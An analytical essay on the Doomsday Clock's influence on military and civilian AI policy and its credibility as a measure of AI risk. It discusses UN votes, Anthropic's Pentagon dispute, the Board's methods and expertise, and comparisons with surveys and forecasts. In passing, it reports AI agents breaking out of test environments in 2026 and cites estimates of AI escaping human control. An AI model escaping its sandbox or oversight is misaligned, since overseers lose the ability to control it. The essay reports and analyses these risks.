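| Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Committee, November 2025 | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Committee, November 2026 | Governance of civilian AI | 79 | 57 | 47 |

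In the United States, a dispute over limits on military AI went to court. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

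The case is weaker evidence about the Board's request than it may appear, because a government can reject a supplier's limits and still accept limits it negotiates with other governments. But the same administration has voted against the UN resolutions and did not join the Spanish declaration. Together, these decisions suggest little interest in the guidelines the Board proposed.

### Does the Clock reach the people who decide?

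The Clock reaches the public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2023 Doomsday Clock mentions* lists coverage by Reuters, the BBC, CNN, the *New York Times* and many others. According to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, the Bulletin's website has more than 500,000 readers a month and 7,500 libraries carry its magazine. But these figures cover all the Bulletin's work, not just the Clock. Its most-read article of 2025, with about 430,000 views, was about an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

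Some of the attention the Clock receives goes to AI. In 2026 the subheading of The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* was about AI in military systems, although most of the article covered nuclear tensions and wars. Such a headline may be the only news a general reader sees that month about AI in nuclear command. The message loses detail as it is repeated, even within the Bulletin. In its annual report, the request for talks on military guidelines became a call to "create international guidelines on the use of AI".

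The Bulletin also works through advocacy groups. Before each announcement, it gives them material and suggests ways to use the Clock, and it says this work has led to op-eds, blogs and email campaigns. Most of the ten groups it names work on nuclear weapons, but one, the Future of Life Institute, is best known for its work on AI. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, was among the critics of the Geneva outcome on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

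The Board can count this as success by its own standard. Daniel Holz, its chair, said in Dombovari's press release that the Clock's purpose is "to start a global conversation". It is much harder to establish whether that conversation has changed any government's AI policy, and figures on readers and press coverage are not enough to do so.

The case that the Board has influenced governments rests mainly on timing and access. The Board wrote in January 2020 that nuclear command and control must stay under human control, nearly five years before Biden and Xi said something similar and almost six before the General Assembly did. The Clock also brings its experts public attention. When a UN committee approved the nuclear resolution in 2025, NHK (2025), Japan's public broadcaster, asked the chair of the body behind the Clock for comment. He called the integration of AI into nuclear weapons terrifying,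 and feared it was in some sense inevitable without very strong pressure against it. Repeated coverage like this can make a demand familiar to officials who never read the Board's statement.

But the demands have other, better documented origins. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for about a decade when the Board gave AI its own heading in 2024, and the summits on military AI had started the year before. By 2022, American policy already required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In resolution 80/23 the Assembly cited its own earlier documents, the understanding between Biden and Xi, and the policy of France and Britain, but not the Clock or the Bulletin. UN resolutions seldom credit magazines, so the omission doesn't show that the Board had no influence, but nothing in the text shows that it did.

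The United States went from supporting a UN resolution on military AI to opposing it after a change of president. It did so even though the Clock was closer to midnight in 2025 than in 2024 and the Board had become more specific about AI in targeting and nuclear command. Officials can also acknowledge the Clock without acting on it. In 2023 Reuters ran the headline "Kremlin expresses alarm over 'Doomsday Clock'" while Russia was fighting the war that had moved the hands.

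Members of the Board may not have expected much more. Experts at the 2024 announcement said that weapons technology was hard to govern and effective action seemed unlikely, according to Medill's *Doomsday Clock holds global disaster at 90 seconds to midnight*. The Clock most plausibly helps keep other people's proposals in the news. Establishing that it does more would take evidence from inside governments, such as a memo, a minister's account or a parliamentary debate showing that the Clock changed someone's position on AI.

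## Whether the Clock is a credible assessment of AI risk

The people who run the Clock claim less for it than its headlines suggest. Holz, the Board's chair, wants it to start a conversation, and Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, called it "really a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Critics object that a metaphor counted in seconds looks like a measurement. Their case against the number is strong on AI, because it carries almost no information about the technology, but their case against the written statement is weaker because readers can check its arguments.

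### A doctor's diagnosis

The fullest defence comes from Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from 2005 to 2015. In the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), she denied that the Board was forecasting. She said it looked at past events, at trends such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and at what leaders and institutions were doing about them. She compared the Board to a doctor who reads the lab tests, talks to the patient and then reaches a judgement.

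Holz described how the Board sets the Clock in *Doomsday Clock*, an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of extinction from AI. Groups of members write papers on their own fields and present them to the rest of the Board. Holz said the biologists usually give the most frightening presentation. The Board then considers whether things have got better or worse over the past year and settles on a time by discussion and consensus.

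Some outside experts think the Clock is right not to rely on probabilities. In remarks republished by CSER, the Cambridge centre he directed, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said there was little data on events that are very rare or have never happened, but that "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis" lay behind the Clock. The Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* treats the lack of probabilities as a merit because estimating them is so hard and contentious.

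The comparison with a doctor has a weakness, because doctors know how earlier patients' cases turned out. Holz admitted that humanity has "had one run at it", so the Board can see symptoms getting worse but has no past cases to show what they lead to. It can at least study eighty years of near misses with nuclear weapons, but advanced AI has a far shorter record.

### What four seconds mean

The Board has never published a probability, a weight for each threat or a rule that turns evidence into seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023) calls the Clock a subjective measure that was never meant to be a scientific instrument. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes the Clock's "faux precision" and traces it to the first setting, which Martyl Langsdorf put at seven minutes because "it looked good to my eye".

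Changes in the Clock's setting do not give the chance of a catastrophe, let alone AI's share of it. The move from 89 to 85 seconds cut the remaining time by 4.5 percent, and the present setting is one twelfth of the 17 minutes set in 1991. If danger rose in inverse proportion to the time left, the world would be 4.7 percent more dangerous than in 2025 and twelve times as dangerous as in 1991, but the Board has never said that it does. The same move could equally be described as 4 of the 1,020 seconds between the 1991 setting and midnight, or 0.4 percent.

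| Year | Seconds to midnight | Cut in remaining time | AI in that year's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120 to 100 | 17 percent | technology section only |
| 2023 | 100 to 90 | 10 percent | absent |
| 2024 | 90, unchanged | none | own heading |
| 2025 | 90 to 89 | 1.1 percent | under other dangers |
| 2026 | 89 to 85 | 4.5 percent | opening paragraph |

The Board moved the hands a total of 30 seconds in 2020 and 2023, when AI was marginal or missing in its statements, and only five seconds in the three years when it wrote most about AI. This doesn't show that the Board thought AI was unimportant. The hands can't pass midnight, so the steps have to shrink as they get closer, and a second in 2026 may not represent the same change in risk as a second in 2020.

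The small steps have annoyed people who share the Board's fears. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive American news site, published a peace-movement attack on that year's one-second move. The article listed the Board's own warnings, including those on AI in military targeting and on AI-designed biological weapons, and asked how they could add up to a single second. It suggested that the Board was hedging in case nothing happened and the warnings looked foolish. The Board had already said that, this close to midnight, even one second should count as "an indication of extreme danger". That may be so, but then readers can learn nothing from the size of a move, and the four-second move in 2026 need not mean more than the one-second move in 2025.

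Holz has his own estimates of the risk. He told Shapira he would be shocked if the chance of civilisation ending from any cause over roughly a century were below 20 percent, and his best guess was 30 or 40 percent, perhaps as much as 50. He put the chance of a superintelligent AI escaping human control by 2050 at 10 to 20 percent, with large uncertainty. These are one astrophysicist's estimates, and the Board has not adopted them. They can't be worked out from the Clock, and Holz conceded that "eighty-five seconds" is not a helpful answer to a question about probability. He is trying to write a "doomsday equation" that would set out each threat and its effects on the others, and he would like it to inform future settings.

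It is not obvious that publishing a probability would be an improvement. In *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the chance of nuclear war at 1.4 percent a year, based on the absence of one since 1945. His result matches an old rule for events that have not yet happened, which puts the yearly chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without one. Seventy years give 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.036 to 5.1 percent, so the top was about 140 times the bottom.

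Sandberg thought the single figure "actively misleading", because it sounds exact but depends on assumptions, at least one of which is probably wrong. The method fails completely for AI. The same rule, applied to the four years since ChatGPT's release, would give a one in six chance of an AI catastrophe every year, which reflects only how short the record is. Sandberg preferred to admit the uncertainty and call a risk "unacceptably high". In his view, the Clock measures how urgent the situation feels to the people who set it. That seems right, and it makes the Clock useful in the way a survey of worried experts is useful.

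### The Cuban missile crisis

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Months later it was moved back to twelve minutes. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) joked that, by the Clock's measure, the crisis was "a time of optimism compared with today". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly noted in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the Clock was farther from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer 2007.

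Benedict replied that too little was known during the Cuban Missile Crisis to justify moving the Clock, and that the US and Soviet governments afterwards set up a direct line and signed a test ban treaty. Even UnHerd's hostile *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) grants that the crisis ended too quickly for the Clock to respond. The Bulletin also could not have known about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. Eugene Rabinowitch, who set the Clock at the time, had always meant it to show changes in the underlying level of danger rather than the ups and downs of a crisis.

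These replies cover the crisis itself but not the two years before it. Rabinowitch had moved the hand back from two minutes to seven in 1960, and nuclear forces' poor control over their own weapons was part of the underlying danger he wanted to show.

The same two difficulties, speed and secrecy, apply to AI. The January 2026 setting came too early to reflect the disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. The companies that build the strongest models hold much of the evidence on what those models can do, so an outside committee may learn of a close call long afterwards, as the public did with Arkhipov.

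The Clock's history also makes "closest ever" a doubtful comparison. One editor chose two minutes to midnight in 1953 with hydrogen bombs in mind, while the committee that chose 85 seconds in 2026 was considering nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and AI. Because the list of dangers grew, the hands could have moved forward even if the original dangers had stayed the same.

### Several threats on one dial

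The Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene* questions whether one clock can measure both nuclear war, which would be sudden, and climate change, which is slow. It also shows how a single number can hide the way the Board weighed different events. In 2015 diplomats reached a nuclear deal with Iran and a climate agreement in Paris, yet the hands stayed at three minutes to midnight the following January. A reader could not tell whether the Board had dismissed the good news or balanced it against bad news elsewhere. A good year for arms control could hide an alarming year in AI in the same way.

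Some critics object to having AI on the list at all. Pinker, in an essay adapted from his book, argued that people can worry about only so much, and that adding exotic scenarios to real threats such as nuclear war "can only dilute the sense of urgency". He counted annihilation by AI as exotic and compared it with the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He found it absurd to think that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing how it works.

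Chivian (2018), who co-founded a physicians' movement that won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear war, replied in the Bulletin that people cannot prevent dangers they don't recognise. Events have also weakened Pinker's point about testing. He assumes that testing is a safe way to find out what a system does, but the agents that broke out in 2026 were being tested at the time.

Shapira has the opposite complaint, as he thinks the Board's list dilutes AI. He told Holz that the 2026 statement "doesn't talk about misalignment risk", his term for the unintended aims that could lead to a loss of control. Holz answered that the Board does discuss it and is growing more concerned partly because of it, though "we may not explicitly list it", and said he would read the statement again. This is the most damaging criticism of the AI content, because the public cannot learn about a worry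 that influenced the Board but does not appear in its text, and other experts cannot challenge it.

The defence of the single number is that the threats can't be separated. Benedict compared asking which is worse to standing in a burning house and arguing about whether to die of smoke or a falling beam. Holz returned to the launch-button puzzle, in which AI starts a nuclear war. His own test is to compare a world that has the threat with one that doesn't, which he explained using climate change.

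The share of risk attributed to AI depends on the method of counting. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and that AI in early-warning systems raises this to 1.5 percent. AI accounts for a third of the total by Holz's test, but for none of it if risk is attributed only to the weapon that kills people. Holz's test is the better one, and it justifies putting AI on a list that began with the bomb. But the Board should also publish how much each threat contributes, because a government deciding whether to spend its effort on warheads or on warning systems needs to know AI's share and can't work it out from the total alone.

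### A science-oriented advocacy group

The 2026 statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists supports the Associated Press's description of the organization, which appeared in a report reprinted as The Journal's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). The Bulletin accused the Trump administration of having "essentially declared war on renewable energy" and asked Congress to repudiate the president's policy. It also called the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety".

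The language is harsher in the longer section on technology, where the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists condemned "ignorance-driven, meat-ax budget cuts" to research and wrote that people who spread disinformation now held political office. According to The Weather Network's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026), Bell also cited Trump's actions against universities, the civil service and news organisations.

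Benedict answered the charge of political bias in 2015. Survival, she wrote, "is not a political agenda", and the Clock had moved away from midnight as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. In fact, six of its eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans, which strengthens her point. She also claimed that the hand had moved back almost as often as forward, but this overstated the balance even then, since it had moved back eight times and forward 13 times. It has now moved forward 19 times, and it last moved back in 2010.

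The Board's history suggests that it isn't simply partisan. In 2026 it also blamed Russia and China, and it wrote that other major powers share the American preference for AI innovation over safety. But advocacy affects what a document includes. The Board treated the revocation as obviously dangerous without explaining which protections had been lost or how much they had achieved. An assessment written to inform both sides would have needed that explanation. Without it, a reader who supports the president has an easy excuse to ignore the rest, including the warning about AI in nuclear command, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of Trump.

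### Who on the Board works on AI

The full 2026 statement includes biographies of seventeen Board members. One member, David Kuhlman, is a management consultant who chairs the Bulletin's Governing Board and does not take part in setting the Clock. Of the other sixteen, at least six work mainly on nuclear weapons, and one, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, researches AI. The Board's membership list from spring 2024, a few months after it first gave AI its own heading, includes no AI researchers. The closest specialist was Herb Lin, who works on cyber policy.

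The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026) announced the two appointments in June 2026. Lin returned after leaving in 2025. Lewis is an expert on nuclear weapons in Asia who also serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. He should know more than most outsiders about what such models can do, but his role also ties him to a company whose products the Board has to judge. The Bulletin disclosed this tie. Neither man took part in setting the Clock in January.

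The Board's members are better qualified to assess much of what it writes about than the count suggests. Whether a president can rely on an AI system's report of incoming missiles is largely a question about nuclear command, and some members have spent their careers on that subject. Its biologists can judge whether an AI-designed pathogen is plausible. The gap in the Board's expertise is on questions about AI systems themselves, such as whether they will develop aims of their own and whether anyone could stop them.

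The few Board members who have publicly stated views on those questions disagree sharply. Mitchell argued in a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI does not pose an existential threat. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear expert on the Board, praised Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. Both were on the Board when it agreed to set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. That consensus setting leaves out their disagreement, which is some of the most useful information the Board has about AI.

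### How other assessments handle AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a scientific review of the subject. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026, a week after the Clock's announcement. Yoshua Bengio leads its team of more than a hundred experts, who receive comments on drafts from a panel with nominees from about thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report cites research for its claims and describes disagreements instead of settling them. The first edition, of January 2025, reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but worried about its severity. The Board had reported a similar split in 2024, in much less detail.

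The UN's scientific panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. The General Assembly asked the panel to summarize existing research each year in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Such a summary can include conflicting findings. However, the panel is not free of politics either, because governments elected its members.

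Surveys show disagreement most directly because they include the spread of answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question mentioned humans failing to control advanced AI. If the wording can double the answer, neither figure should be treated as a measurement of the risk.

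The Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce a more credible assessment with a 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, argued with each other and revised their estimates. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters, a gap that months of argument had barely narrowed.

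Stated probabilities have the advantage that events can show some of them to be wrong. In the same tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at about 2 percent and the experts at about 9 percent, and AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI, which is a reason to doubt their low figures for extinction too. Nothing short of a catastrophe could show the Clock to be wrong in this way, and even a catastrophe could not show the Board that 85 seconds should have been 60 or 200.

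The other assessments lack the Clock's range. The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and does not compare its risks with those of global warming or the nuclear arms race. Neither the report nor the UN panel tells governments what to do, and neither has a symbol that a newspaper can explain in one line.

### Warning and measurement

Most of the critics would accept a warning that wasn't presented as a measurement. Ball (2023) is an exception. In *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, he doubts that it is news when "someone with a loudhailer shouts that the world is doomed". Pinker fears that such warnings make people give up. He cites a 2013 survey in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should look after themselves and their families. The survey can't show that warnings caused the resignation. Salon (2023) is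 more sympathetic to the use of fear but finds it hard to know whether the Clock produces the kind of fear that moves people to act.

Sandberg argues that a prediction of doom can be useful for the direction it gives, even if it provides no useful information. A committee can support the claim that things are worse than last year, and explain why, without a formula. Bell made a similar claim when she told Levy (2026), in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, that the Clock "illuminates our current reality".

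In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the Clock a "universally recognized indicator of the world's vulnerability", and Holz told Shapira that this was the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history. An indicator that rates 2026 as more dangerous than 1953 and 1962 is a measurement, however rough, so the Bulletin can't answer every question about method by calling the Clock a metaphor.

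Holz's argument about interactions is a good reason to consider AI alongside nuclear weapons and biology, and a single Clock time is enough to tell the public that the overall situation is getting worse. But anyone deciding what to do about AI needs more detail. The Board could keep the single time and also publish, for each threat, whether it had grown over the year, how confident the members were and where they disagreed. Holz's groups already write papers on each field before the Board meets, so much of the material exists.
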